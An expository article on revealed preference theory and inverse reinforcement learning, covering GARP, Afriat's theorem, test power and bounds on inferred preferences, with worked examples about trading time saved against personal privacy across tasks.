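# Revealed preference tests as a guide to learning shared values from varied tasks

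## What it means to learn values from choices

Learning values from choices means inferring what a person cares about from what they do, then using that to predict their further choices or to choose on their behalf. Revealed preference theory, a part of economics, is the study of what a finite list of purchases implies about the buyer's tastes. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a part of machine learning, is the study of how to infer a goal that would explain a recorded sequence of actions. Both bear on the problem any assistant, human or program, faces when it must act for a person in a new task after watching that person act in others.

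People carry many of the same concerns from task to task. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe someone who gets coffee, drives to work and deals with co-workers in a single day. Each task has its own goal, but the person also wants to stay healthy, keep their finances sound and act morally and legally throughout. An example that is easier to calculate with is a person who cares about saving time and keeping personal details private. A delivery company, an airport and an online shop each offer to save this person time in return for personal details, each at a different rate. An assistant that has seen the person deal with the delivery company and the airport has to decide what to tell the shop.

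Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, trace the economic work to Samuelson in 1938 and Houthakker in 1950, who both assumed that the economist sees everything a consumer would buy at every possible price. They credit Afriat with working out, in 1967, what a finite set of choices can establish. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test such data for consistency with utility maximisation, recover the preferences behind them and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for the utility function. In machine learning, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

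Economists and reinforcement learning researchers want the answer for somewhat different reasons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls economics an "inference culture", which tries to understand the world, and reinforcement learning a "control culture", which tries to act in it. In practice, both predict behaviour under conditions absent from the data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example from each field. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences over cars under Denmark's very high new-car tax, which had hardly varied, and then computed what would happen under a range of other rates. Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality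 by 16 to 24%.

### Choices, budget sets and utility functions

A preference relation ranks options two at a time. Economists usually require it to be complete, meaning the person can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. A utility function gives each option a number, higher for options the person prefers, so every utility function produces a preference relation. In the running example, an option is a pair (m, k), where m is the number of minutes saved and k is the number of details kept private.

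For each task, choice data include the option the person chose and the set of options that were available, called the budget set. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the consumer setting, where an option is a bundle of goods. The economist sees the bundle x that the consumer bought and the prices p, and the budget set contains every bundle y that would have cost no more than x, p·y ≤ p·x.

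Minutes saved and details kept fit this scheme. Suppose the delivery company asks for up to ten details and cuts the wait by 2 minutes for each one it gets. Handing over all ten yields (20, 0), handing over none yields (0, 10), and the budget set is every pair (m, k) with m + 2k ≤ 20. The price of keeping a detail is the 2 minutes given up. If the airport cuts the queue by 6 minutes per detail, the price is 6 minutes and the budget set is m + 6k ≤ 60.

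A utility function U rationalises the data if, in every record, the chosen option x scores at least as high as every other option y in the budget set, so that U(x) ≥ U(y). If the person keeps all ten details from the delivery company, then U has to score (0, 10) at least as high as (20, 0), (10, 5) and every other pair on offer. A single U on which more is always better can rationalise all the records exactly when the data satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which forbids certain circular patterns of choice.

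### Policies and reward functions

Many tasks are a series of steps, where an early action changes what is possible later. IRL describes such a task with a set of states, which are the situations the person can be in, and a set of actions. The environment's transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward function r gives each state a number, and so plays the part that a utility function plays for bundles. Amin and colleagues define the value of a policy π as its expected reward over time, with later rewards counting for less:

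V(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + … ]

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the person passes through, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The factor (1 − γ) only makes the weights on the periods add up to 1. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

It is often hard to write a reward function down state by state. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take driving as their example, where a programmer would have to specify exactly how to trade off the different things that matter. They treat the expert's reward as a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s). A feature φ is some measurable property of a state, and its weight w is how much the person cares about it. The value of a policy is then a weighted sum as well:

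V(π) = w₁μ₁(π) + … + w_dμ_d(π)

where μᵢ(π) is the discounted average amount of feature i that the policy produces.

Suppose the person orders from the online shop every week. With an account, each order takes 5 minutes less, but the shop holds the person's address. As a guest, the person saves no time but keeps one detail, the address, private. With γ = 0.9, opening an account at once produces the features (5, 0), and staying a guest forever produces (0, 1). Ordering once as a guest and then opening an account produces (4.5, 0.1), because the first week carries a tenth of the total weight. If a private detail is worth 12 minutes to the person, the three policies have values of 5, 12 and 5.7.

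The whole sequence of actions is now a single pair of numbers, like a bundle of goods. Amin and colleagues use this reduction in their proofs, where each policy counts as one option and the environment determines which options are available. The reduction also lets results from the two fields inform each other, because choosing a policy in an environment is, for this purpose, much the same as choosing a bundle from a budget set.

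### What a single task leaves open

The smallest possible task is a single choice between two options. For example, an app offers to save a person 10 minutes in exchange for a phone number, and the person refuses. If each option is written as (minutes saved, details kept private), the person chose (0, 1) over (10, 0). Every utility function in the table below rationalises that choice. The last column shows the result of applying each function to a new task, in which giving up one detail saves 30 minutes.

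| Utility function | Score of sharing | Score of refusing | Best choice when sharing saves 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| m + 12k | 10 | 12 | Share (30 against 12) |
| m + 50k | 10 | 50 | Refuse (50 against 30) |
| 2m + 100k | 20 | 100 | Refuse (100 against 60) |
| k | 0 | 1 | Refuse (1 against 0) |
| 0 for every option | 0 | 0 | Either |

The bottom row represents a person who is indifferent between all options. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a constant utility function like this rationalises every possible dataset, so the hypothesis of utility maximisation has no testable content until the economist adds a restriction. The usual restriction is that more is better, which here means that U must rise whenever the person gets more minutes or more privacy. This rules out the last two rows.

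The difference between the second and third rows never matters, because doubling every score leaves the ranking of options unchanged in every task. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) notes that any increasing transformation of a utility function makes the same choices best, and argues that a single best estimate is therefore not useful and that the learner should report a set of utility functions. The fitting set consists of all utility functions in the learner's allowed class that rationalise the choices so far.

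The difference between the first two rows matters. To fix the scale, let each minute have a weight of 1, and let w be the number of minutes that one private detail is worth. The refusal shows only that w is at least 10. A person with w = 12 and a person with w = 50 would both refuse the app's current offer, but if it rose to 30 minutes, the first would accept and the second would still refuse. Seeing the same person refuse the same offer again would not help, because each refusal gives the learner the same inequality.

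Sequential tasks have this ambiguity too, and richer behaviour does not remove it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not pin down the reward function. Rawat and Rust describe one large family of rewards that a learner cannot tell apart. Take a reward r(s, a) that may depend on the action a as well as the state s, choose any function h that assigns a number to each state, and form

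r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(next state)] − h(s)

The new reward adds an amount for the state the person is moving to, then subtracts it once they are there. Over a whole course of action these changes cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the optimal policy stays the same.

In the online shop example, suppose one reward function subtracts the equivalent of 9 minutes when the person hands over an address, and another subtracts 1 minute in each later week that the shop holds it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weekly penalties also add up to 9 minutes, so the two rewards recommend the same behaviour, but only because this shop keeps addresses for ever. Now suppose the person meets a shop that deletes the address after one week and saves them 5 minutes if they supply it. The first reward still recommends refusing, since the 9-minute penalty is more than the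 5 minutes saved, but the second recommends accepting, since its penalty has fallen to 0.9 minutes.

A reward can even fit a person's choices perfectly while containing no information about their motives. Rawat and Rust note that if the learner assumes people choose at random but favour better actions, it can set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reproduces the observed behaviour exactly, but because the reward only restates that behaviour, it is no guide to what the person would do in a changed environment.

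### From familiar tasks to new ones

These problems do not arise while the tasks stay the same. Amin and colleagues observe that if the person repeatedly faces the same environment and goal, a learner can copy the first demonstration and act optimally from then on without knowing the reward function. Doing well on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence that a learner has understood the person's values, since a learner that had only memorised behaviour would do equally well.

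This is why the subject concerns researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to. A system that has guessed someone's values wrongly may serve them well in every task they have checked and badly in the next. Amin and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car with a reward for parallel parking, which parks successfully but boxes in the neighbouring vehicles. The parking reward leaves out the principles of good driving, which apply to every manoeuvre. Rawat and Rust recount a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues in which an artificial four-legged "ant" trained by imitation failed completely once the experimenters disabled two of its legs. A method designed to separate the reward from the workings of the training environment allowed the ant to develop a new crawling gait. Moving an ant's body is far removed from human values, but the imitator failed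 for the same reason as in the shop example, because what it had learned depended on conditions that then changed.

The remedy that Amin and colleagues study is to watch the same person in several different tasks. They treat the person's reward as a fixed component common to all tasks plus a known goal for each task. New tasks can distinguish between candidates that fit the earlier choices equally well. If the person in the running example turns down 30 minutes for a detail, w is at least 30, and if the person accepts, w is between 10 and 30. The learner may not need to find w exactly. An assistant that knows only that w is at least 10 can already refuse every offer of less than 10 minutes per detail. At 30 minutes, it has to guess. If w is 12 and the assistant refuses, the person loses the equivalent of 18 minutes, and if w is 50 and it shares the detail, the person loses the equivalent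 of 20. The learner's regret is this shortfall from the best available choice, measured by the person's true utility.

How many tasks must a learner observe, and of what kind, before it can rely on its estimate of the shared values to keep regret low in tasks it has not seen? How small must the set of values that fit the observed choices be by then?

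## Testing whether one utility function could explain the choices

Before working out which utility function a person has, an assistant needs to know whether any single one fits all the choices it has seen them make. If none does, the assistant has no utility function to apply to a new task. The test requires only the prices and quantities in the data.

Suppose a hotel and a clinic both offer the person a faster check-in in return for personal details. The hotel asks for up to five details and saves 2 minutes for each, so in the earlier notation its budget set is m + 2k ≤ 10. The clinic asks for up to ten and saves half a minute for each, so its budget set is 2m + k ≤ 10. The hotel's prices are (1, 2), the clinic's are (2, 1), and both budgets are 10. Minutes and details can come in fractions, as goods usually do in this theory.

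### The generalised axiom of revealed preference

Let x_t be the bundle the person chose in task t, at prices p_t. If another bundle x_s would have cost no more, so that p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t, the choice directly reveals x_t to be at least as good as x_s. If x_s would have cost strictly less, the person could have had x_s and something extra, so the choice reveals x_t to be strictly better. We can also chain these comparisons. If x₁ is revealed better than x₂, and x₂ better than x₃, we can rank x₁ above x₃ even if the person never had to choose between them.

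GARP requires that whenever the choices reveal x_t to be at least as good as x_s, directly or through a chain, x_t was not cheaper than x_s in the task where the person chose x_s. In symbols, p_s·x_t ≥ p_s·x_s.

Suppose the person chooses (4, 3) at the hotel and (3, 4) at the clinic. The clinic bundle would have cost 3 + 8 = 11 at the hotel, and the hotel bundle would have cost 8 + 3 = 11 at the clinic. The person could not have afforded either bundle in the other place, so the choices do not show which bundle the person prefers, and GARP holds.

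Now suppose the person chooses (2, 4) at the hotel and (4, 2) at the clinic. Each bundle costs 10 where the person chose it and 8 in the other place. At the hotel the person could have had (6, 2), which is better than (4, 2) by two minutes, but took (2, 4). At the clinic they could have had (2, 6), which is better than (2, 4) by two details, but took (4, 2). A utility function that rises with minutes and details could explain both choices only if it scored each chosen bundle above the other, which is impossible.

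The person who fails the test may still have sensible reasons, such as being in a hurry at the clinic but not at the hotel. The failure only rules out a single utility function over minutes and details that governs both tasks. Splitting a person's utility into a lasting part and a task goal requires further conditions, such as weak separability, which means that the person's ranking of some goods doesn't depend on how much they have of the others.

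Comparing choices two at a time is not always enough. Suppose the person also cares about avoiding advertisements, and faces three tasks in which the prices of minutes, details and advertisements avoided are (2, 1, 3), (3, 2, 1) and (1, 3, 2). They choose only 10 minutes in the first task (bundle A), only 10 details in the second (bundle B), and only 10 advertisements avoided in the third (bundle C).

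| Prices | Chosen bundle | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | A | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| (3, 2, 1) | B | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| (1, 3, 2) | C | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Any two of these rows are consistent with each other. For example, the person could have afforded B when they chose A, but could not have afforded A when they chose B. Together, though, the rows imply a ranking of A above B, B above C and C above A.

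A computer can check any finite list of choices in three steps:

1. For every pair of tasks t and s, compare p_t·x_s with p_t·x_t. If x_s would have cost no more, record that x_t is at least as good as x_s.
2. Fill in the chains. Whenever the record ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, add that x is at least as good as z, until nothing new appears. The result is the transitive closure of the direct comparisons.
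3. For every recorded ranking of x_t over x_s, check whether x_t would have cost strictly less than x_s in task s. A single such reversal violates GARP.

The second step is the slowest. Krishnamurthy notes that the standard method, Warshall's algorithm, needs a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of choices. For a hundred tasks, that is about a million operations, which is trivial for a computer.

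### Afriat's theorem

Obviously, a person who maximises an increasing utility function will satisfy GARP. Afriat proved that the converse also holds, so that GARP captures everything utility maximisation implies for a finite list of choices. For choices that each use up a linear budget at positive prices, the following statements are equivalent:

1. The choices satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers u_t and λ_t, one pair for each task, with every λ_t above zero, such that u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t · p_t·(x_s − x_t) for every pair of tasks t and s. These are the Afriat inequalities.
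3. Some increasing, continuous and concave utility function rationalises the choices.

A utility function is concave if the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least as high as the same mixture of their utilities. The number u_t is the utility of the bundle chosen in task t, and λ_t is roughly how much utility one more unit of budget would have added in that task. The inequality limits how much utility x_s can have, given what it would have cost in task t.

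Once a learner has the numbers, it can write down a utility function directly:

U(x) = the smallest, over all tasks t, of u_t + λ_t · p_t·(x − x_t)

Each task defines a flat surface whose height at x rises with the cost of x at that task's prices, and U(x) is the height of the lowest surface at x. At a chosen bundle x_t, the surface for task t has height u_t, and the Afriat inequalities guarantee that no other surface is lower, so U(x_t) = u_t. Any other bundle the person could afford in task t costs no more than x_t at that task's prices, so the surface for task t is no higher than u_t there, and neither is U. The person therefore chose a best available bundle in every task, according to U.

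For the consistent choices at the hotel and clinic, each bundle cost 1 more than the budget in the other place, so the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ + λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + λ₂. Setting u₁ and u₂ to 10 and λ₁ and λ₂ to 1 satisfies both. The utility function is then the smaller of m + 2k and 2m + k. Both chosen bundles score 10, and no other bundle available to the person at either place scores higher. These values are not unique, since setting u₂ to 11 instead also works and gives a utility function that ranks the clinic bundle above the hotel one.

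For the inconsistent choices, each bundle cost 2 less than the budget in the other place. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when λ₁ and λ₂ are both positive.

The hard part of the theorem is showing that GARP guarantees a solution. Krishnamurthy gives a short proof for the case where no chosen bundle exactly exhausts the budget of another task. In at least one task, the person could not have afforded any of the other chosen bundles. Otherwise one could keep moving from each choice to another chosen bundle that was affordable there until a bundle repeated, which GARP forbids. Krishnamurthy sets that task aside, finds numbers for the remaining ones, and then adds it back. Its bundle gets a u low enough to satisfy the inequalities from the other tasks, then a λ large enough to satisfy its own. Raising λ only loosens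 the task's own inequalities, because all the other bundles cost more than its budget. Repeating this step builds the solution one task at a time.

A learner can give the inequalities to a linear programming solver, which looks for numbers that meet a list of linear constraints. With N tasks there are 2N unknowns and about N² inequalities. Multiplying all the u's and λ's by the same positive number doesn't affect whether the inequalities hold, so the learner can require each λ to be at least 1 instead of just positive.

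The theorem does not restrict what the person wants. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes GARP as a test for language models and stresses that a model could satisfy all the axioms while pursuing a terrible objective.

### Why choices from linear budgets cannot test concavity

The third statement of the theorem means that if any increasing utility function fits the choices, a concave one fits too. A finite list of choices from linear budgets can therefore never show that a person's utility is not concave.

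Someone whose utility is m² + k² likes extremes. They would rather have (10, 0) than (5, 5), and would spend their whole budget on whichever good is cheaper. Someone whose utility is m + k would also spend everything on the cheaper good, although their utility is concave. The two people differ only when the goods have the same price. The first then picks one of the two ends of the budget line, while the second is indifferent between all the bundles on it. An observer who sees a single choice at one end cannot tell whether the chooser would have minded a bundle in the middle.

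*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) calls this partial observability. The data contain one best option from each task, and other options may have been just as good. If the observer could see every bundle the person considered best, the absence of intermediate bundles would reveal the preference for extremes.

This matters for an assistant because the two people would choose differently in other tasks. Given a choice between (9, 0) and (5, 5), the first would take (9, 0), which has a utility of 81 for them, compared with 50 for (5, 5). The second would take (5, 5), which has a utility of 10 for them, compared with 9 for (9, 0). The assistant may still predict the first person's choice wrongly, even after watching them choose from any number of linear budgets.

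### Tasks that do not look like shopping

Few tasks offer a constant rate of exchange. A website may save a user a lot of time for the first detail and very little for the fifth, or it may cap the total time saved. *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets* (Forges and Minelli, 2006) extends the theorem to budget sets with curved or kinked edges. The extension requires that anyone who could choose a bundle could also choose less of everything, and that the chosen bundle lie on the outer edge of the set.

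They describe each budget set by an increasing function g_t that is zero or less for the available bundles and exactly zero at the chosen one. In the linear case, g_t(x) is p_t·(x − x_t), the amount by which x exceeds the budget. Everything else, including the formula for U, stays the same except that g_t(x_s) replaces p_t·(x_s − x_t). If a task has several constraints, such as a price and a cap, Krishnamurthy takes g_t to be the largest of the constraint functions.

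The theorem also covers yes-or-no offers, such as the app's offer in the previous section. Since the person prefers more to less, choosing between two bundles y and z is equivalent to choosing from all bundles that are no larger than y or no larger than z.

With curved budgets, a utility function that fits the choices need not be concave, so concavity can be tested. Suppose the first details handed over save the most time, and the budget sets are m² + 4k² ≤ 29 at the hotel and 4m² + k² ≤ 29 at the clinic. The person chooses (5, 1) at the hotel and (1, 5) at the clinic. Neither bundle was available in the other place, so GARP holds. One utility function that fits is the smaller of m² + 4k² and 4m² + k².

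No concave utility function explains these choices. At the hotel, the person could have moved a twentieth of the way from (5, 1) towards (1, 5), to (4.8, 1.2), with some budget left over. The mirror-image move was possible at the clinic. A concave utility function rates a mixture of two bundles at least as high as the worse of the two, so with the leftover budget the person could have improved on whichever chosen bundle was worse. Forges and Minelli turn this into a general test for smooth budget sets that bulge outwards. Their test replaces the edge of each set with the straight line that touches it at the chosen bundle, then checks GARP again. If the choices pass with the original edges but fail with the straight ones, an increasing utility function fits them but a concave one does not.

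Many options are not bundles of quantities. *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016) allows any kind of option and choice sets of any shape. It replaces "more is better" with a dominance order, which ranks one option above another when everyone would agree it is better. For example, one lottery over money dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amount.

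Their condition combines choices and dominance relations into single chains. It fails if a chain ranks x at least as high as y even though y strictly dominates x. Suppose the person turns down 10 minutes to keep one detail private, choosing (0, 1) over (10, 0), and later takes 8 minutes instead of keeping two details private, choosing (8, 0) over (0, 2). No option appears in both tasks, so the choices alone form no cycle. But (10, 0) dominates (8, 0), which links the two choices into a chain that ranks (0, 1) above (0, 2). Since (0, 2) strictly dominates (0, 1), no utility function that rises with minutes and privacy can explain both choices.

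Nishimura and colleagues prove that a preference relation respecting the dominance order can rationalise the choices if and only if the choices contain no such chain. If there are also finitely many choice sets, and some mild technical conditions hold, a continuous utility function can rationalise them too.

This version suits sequential tasks, where each option is a policy and the available options may be scattered points. In the online shop example from the previous section, the options were (5, 0), (0, 1) and (4.5, 0.1). The test requires the learner to know in advance which features the person would always like more of. Without such a restriction, any choices would pass the test, as with budget data.

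### When a pass means very little

Suppose the hotel keeps its prices at (1, 2) and the budget doubles from 10 to 20. Any bundle that uses up the larger budget costs 20, so the person could not have afforded it with the smaller one. Their choices on the two budget lines will therefore satisfy GARP, even if they choose at random or follow a different principle each time.

This is a problem with the test's power, the probability that it rejects utility maximisation when the person is not in fact maximising a utility function. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, show that power depends on both where budget lines cross and where people choose. Lines that never cross give the test no power, and lines that meet only at a corner give it almost none. They cite a warning by Blundell, Browning and Crawford that annual spending data may have this problem,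 because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable. A learner can still infer something about a person's tastes from choices that give the test little or no power. For example, someone who chooses (4, 3) at the hotel cannot have the utility function m + k, since they would then have chosen (10, 0).

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed measuring a test's power by how often a person choosing at random would fail it. In the simplest version, each bundle on the budget line is equally likely. The original hotel and clinic budget lines cross at (10/3, 10/3), and a third of each line lies inside the other budget set. GARP fails only if both choices fall in those thirds, which happens one time in nine. The person who chose (4, 3) and (3, 4) therefore passed a test that eight out of nine random choosers would also pass.

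Andreoni and colleagues applied Bronars's benchmark to two laboratory experiments. In one, people divided money between themselves and a partner, at different rates of exchange. In the other, they traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. The table gives the percentage of real participants, and of three kinds of simulated random chooser, who violated GARP.

| Choosers | Sharing money | Prizes and chances |
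|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 9% | 44% |
| Random, uniform on each budget line | 75% | 91% |
| Random budget shares, equal on average | 59% | 80% |
| Random budget shares, centred on the real average | 44% | 86% |

Participants in both experiments did much better than chance. The 44% failure rate in the second experiment would look worse than it is without this comparison, because almost all random choosers failed on the same budgets.

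Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, combine the pass rate and the difficulty of the test into one number. They use Selten's measure of predictive success, which is the pass rate minus the share of all possible choices that would pass. The score is close to 1 when people pass a test that almost no other choices would pass, 0 when they pass a test that no choices could fail, and close to −1 when they fail a test that almost all choices would pass. The consistent choices at the hotel and clinic score 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11, and the choices from the doubled budget score 0. If we measure the share of possible choices that would pass using uniform random choices, the participants in the money-sharing experiment score 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66 and those in the prize experiment score 0.56 − 0.09 = 0.47.

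Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers. They found that it can radically change conclusions about how well the theory performs, because a high pass rate may only show that the conditions were easy to meet.

All these figures depend on which alternative to utility maximisation is assumed, and uniform random choice is a rather implausible one. Andreoni and colleagues object that it ignores the choices people actually make. They suggest shuffling the real choices among the participants and counting how many of the resulting made-up participants violate GARP.

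Suppose one person chooses (2, 4) at the hotel and (3, 4) at the clinic, and another chooses (4, 3) and (4, 2). Both pass the test. Shuffling creates a made-up person by drawing a hotel choice and a clinic choice at random from these two people's choices. This produces the inconsistent pair (2, 4) and (4, 2) a quarter of the time, so the power is 25%. If everyone had chosen (4, 3) and (3, 4), shuffling would never produce a violation and the power would be zero. Uniform random choice gives a power of 11% in either case. Shuffling also has a weakness, because it treats a person's choices in different tasks as unrelated, even though someone who strongly values privacy at the hotel probably does at the clinic too.

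Adams and Crawford remark that there are many alternatives to rational choice and "no obvious benchmark" (quoted in Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026, *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*). One response is to reverse the burden of proof. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the person behaves randomly, and concludes that they approximately maximise utility only if the data reject that assumption. Budgets that never cross then provide no evidence of utility maximisation, because random choosers would also pass the test on them.

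Gauthier and colleagues assume that a person's choices change smoothly as prices and income change, but they don't assume a specific model of irrational behaviour. They ask how far those choices could be from maximising any utility function and still pass the test. The answer depends on how many tasks the learner has seen, and ten shopping trips without an inconsistency may be too few to conclude much.

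## The set of utility functions that fit, and how further choices shrink it

When a person's choices satisfy GARP, many utility functions usually fit them, and these may imply different choices in the next task. An assistant can still rely on any conclusion that holds under all of them, and Varian showed how to find such conclusions for choices from linear budgets.

### Bounds on an indifference curve

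An indifference curve joins bundles that a person finds equally good. Varian's method uses past choices to bound the curve through any bundle, including one the person has never chosen.

In the previous section's consistent choices, the person chose (4, 3) at the hotel, where m + 2k ≤ 10, and (3, 4) at the clinic, where 2m + k ≤ 10. Suppose a new service offers (5, 2). This bundle would have cost 9 at the hotel, so choosing (4, 3) there reveals that (4, 3) is strictly better, and anything larger than (4, 3) is better still. Mixtures of (4, 3) and (5, 2), such as (4.5, 2.5), are also at least as good as (5, 2). At any prices, either (4, 3) or (5, 2) costs no more than (4.5, 2.5), so choosing (4.5, 2.5) would reveal that it is at least as good as (5, 2), either directly or by way of (4, 3).

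To find the bundles that are worse than (5, 2), we ask at what prices the person could choose (5, 2) without violating GARP. If a minute costs a and a detail costs b, then (5, 2) costs 5a + 2b and (4, 3) costs 4a + 3b. Choosing (5, 2) when (4, 3) costs no more would contradict the choice at the hotel, so the person can choose (5, 2) only when b is greater than a. At all such prices (6, 1) is cheaper than (5, 2), so (5, 2) must be better than (6, 1), although the person has never chosen either.

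The indifference curve through (5, 2) has to run between the better bundles and the worse ones:

| Minutes saved | Details kept that would make the bundle exactly as good as (5, 2) |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 2, with no upper limit |
| 4 | Between 2 and 3 |
| 6 | Between 1 and 2 |
| 7 | Between 0 and 2 |

The bounds are tight near the bundles the person has chosen and loose elsewhere. Ranking (5, 2) above (6, 1) also requires assuming that the person would choose (5, 2) at some prices, which is true if their utility function is concave. Someone with a taste for extremes could make the same choices at the hotel and clinic and still prefer (6, 1). The learner cannot test concavity using choices from linear budgets, so it has to assume concavity or accept wider bounds.

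The method also assumes that the person maximises a utility function. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) consider consumers whose choices never contradict each other in pairs but do over longer chains, like the person who ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. They show that Varian's bounds may not be informative enough for such people, and derive new bounds.

### What a third task adds

The choices at the hotel and clinic leave the ranking of (4, 3) and (3, 4) open. Each utility function in this table fits both choices:

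| Utility function | Score of (4, 3) | Score of (3, 4) | Best choice when m + k ≤ 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller of m + 2k + 1 and 2m + k | 11 | 10 | (4, 3) |
| Smaller of m + 2k and 2m + k | 10 | 10 | (3.5, 3.5) |
| Smaller of m + 2k and 2m + k + 1 | 10 | 11 | (3, 4) |

Another visit to the hotel would not help to decide between them, since all three already make (4, 3) a best choice there.

A gym asks for up to seven details and saves one minute for each, so its prices are (1, 1) and its budget is 7. Both bundles cost exactly 7, and the last column of the table shows that the three functions lead to different choices. The learner can also use the person's earlier choices to predict this one. Any bundle on the gym's budget line with more than 4 minutes would have cost less than 10 at the hotel, where the person took (4, 3). Any bundle with fewer than 3 minutes would have cost less than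 10 at the clinic, where they took (3, 4). If the person is consistent, they will choose (4, 3), (3, 4) or something in between. That range is a seventh of the line, so a random choice would fall outside it six times out of seven.

If the person chooses (3.5, 3.5), that bundle is at least as good as the other two, but the learner still cannot rank (4, 3) against (3, 4). If they choose (4, 3), it is at least as good as (3, 4), and only the first function in the table still fits.

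Many functions outside the table also fit. One is the smallest of m + 2k, 2m + k and m + k + 3, which gives both (4, 3) and (3, 4) a score of 10. So the person may have been indifferent between the two and taken (4, 3) by chance. A small change in the gym's rates could settle this. At prices (1.1, 1), (4, 3) costs 7.4 and (3, 4) costs 7.3, so someone who spends 7.4 on (4, 3) must strictly prefer it to (3, 4).

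The three choices leave other comparisons open, such as whether (5, 2) ranks above or below (3, 4). The function just described gives (5, 2) a score of 9, which is lower than its score for (3, 4). Another function that fits all three choices is the smallest of m + 2k + 3, 10m + 5k − 40 and m + k + 6, which gives (5, 2) a score of 12 and (3, 4) a score of 10.

The learner knows even less about tasks on a different scale. The airport task in the first section had the budget set m + 6k ≤ 60. The three choices rule out just one bundle on the edge of that set, (0, 10), because the person could have chosen it at the clinic but took (3, 4) instead. The person might do anything else at the airport, from giving up every detail to giving up almost none.

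A narrower class of utility functions would change this. Suppose the learner knew that the person's utility was the smaller of m + 2k + c and 2m + k, with only the number c unknown. The hotel and clinic choices would put c between −1 and 1, and the choice of (4, 3) at the gym would show that c is exactly 1. The learner could then predict that the person would take (60, 0) at the airport. This prediction would be precise, but its reliability would depend on whether the assumed formula was right.

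### Choices from every budget

In some cases, the learner would never discover the person's preferences, however many budgets it added. In 1977, Mas-Colell described two different preference relations that lead to the same choice from every linear budget. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) credits the example to Lloyd Shapley.

This is possible because a choice from a linear budget shows only the slope of the indifference curve at the chosen bundle. Knowing the slope at every bundle is usually enough to draw the curves, but if the slopes change too abruptly from one bundle to the next, more than one set of curves can fit them. A learner that can offer the person any two bundles and see which one they take can still distinguish the two preference relations in the example, because they rank some pairs differently.

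Mas-Colell gave conditions in 1978 that exclude such cases. One of them is that demand be income-Lipschitz, which limits how fast the chosen bundle can change as the budget grows. Hosoya (2022), in *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory*, states the definition. Let f(p, w) be the bundle the person chooses at prices p with budget w. Within any closed and bounded range of positive prices and budgets, there must be a number L such that

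‖f(p, w₁) − f(p, w₂)‖ ≤ L · |w₁ − w₂|

where the left-hand side is the distance between the two bundles. Someone whose purchases of one good rose with the square root of the amount by which their budget exceeded 10 would violate this condition, because just above 10 the rate of increase has no ceiling. The theorem also needs a boundary condition, which governs what the person demands as a price falls towards zero.

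Suppose demand meets both conditions, and the learner sees choices from more and more budgets, so that some observed budget eventually lies as close as we like to any given one. After each choice, the learner picks any preference relation that fits the data so far. Mas-Colell proved that these relations converge to the one that generated the choices. Convergence here means that if the person strictly prefers x to y, the learner's relation will eventually rank x above y, and will do the same for bundles close to x and y.

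Hosoya studies the related case of a learner that has only an estimate of demand. Under a somewhat stronger Lipschitz condition and some further restrictions, small errors in estimated demand produce only small errors in the utility function calculated from it. This holds for bundles that contain some of every good, but it can fail when a good is missing. In the running example, handing over every detail would be one such case.

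Convergence in the limit doesn't guarantee that the learner will be certain of any particular ranking after finitely many choices. *Exact inference from finite market data* (Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis, 2022) provides this guarantee for people with smooth preferences, meaning roughly that their indifference curves have no kinks or flat stretches. If such a person strictly prefers x to y, a chain of revealed preferences will link x to y after finitely many choices. Every utility function in the fitting set then ranks x above y, so the learner can be sure of the ranking.

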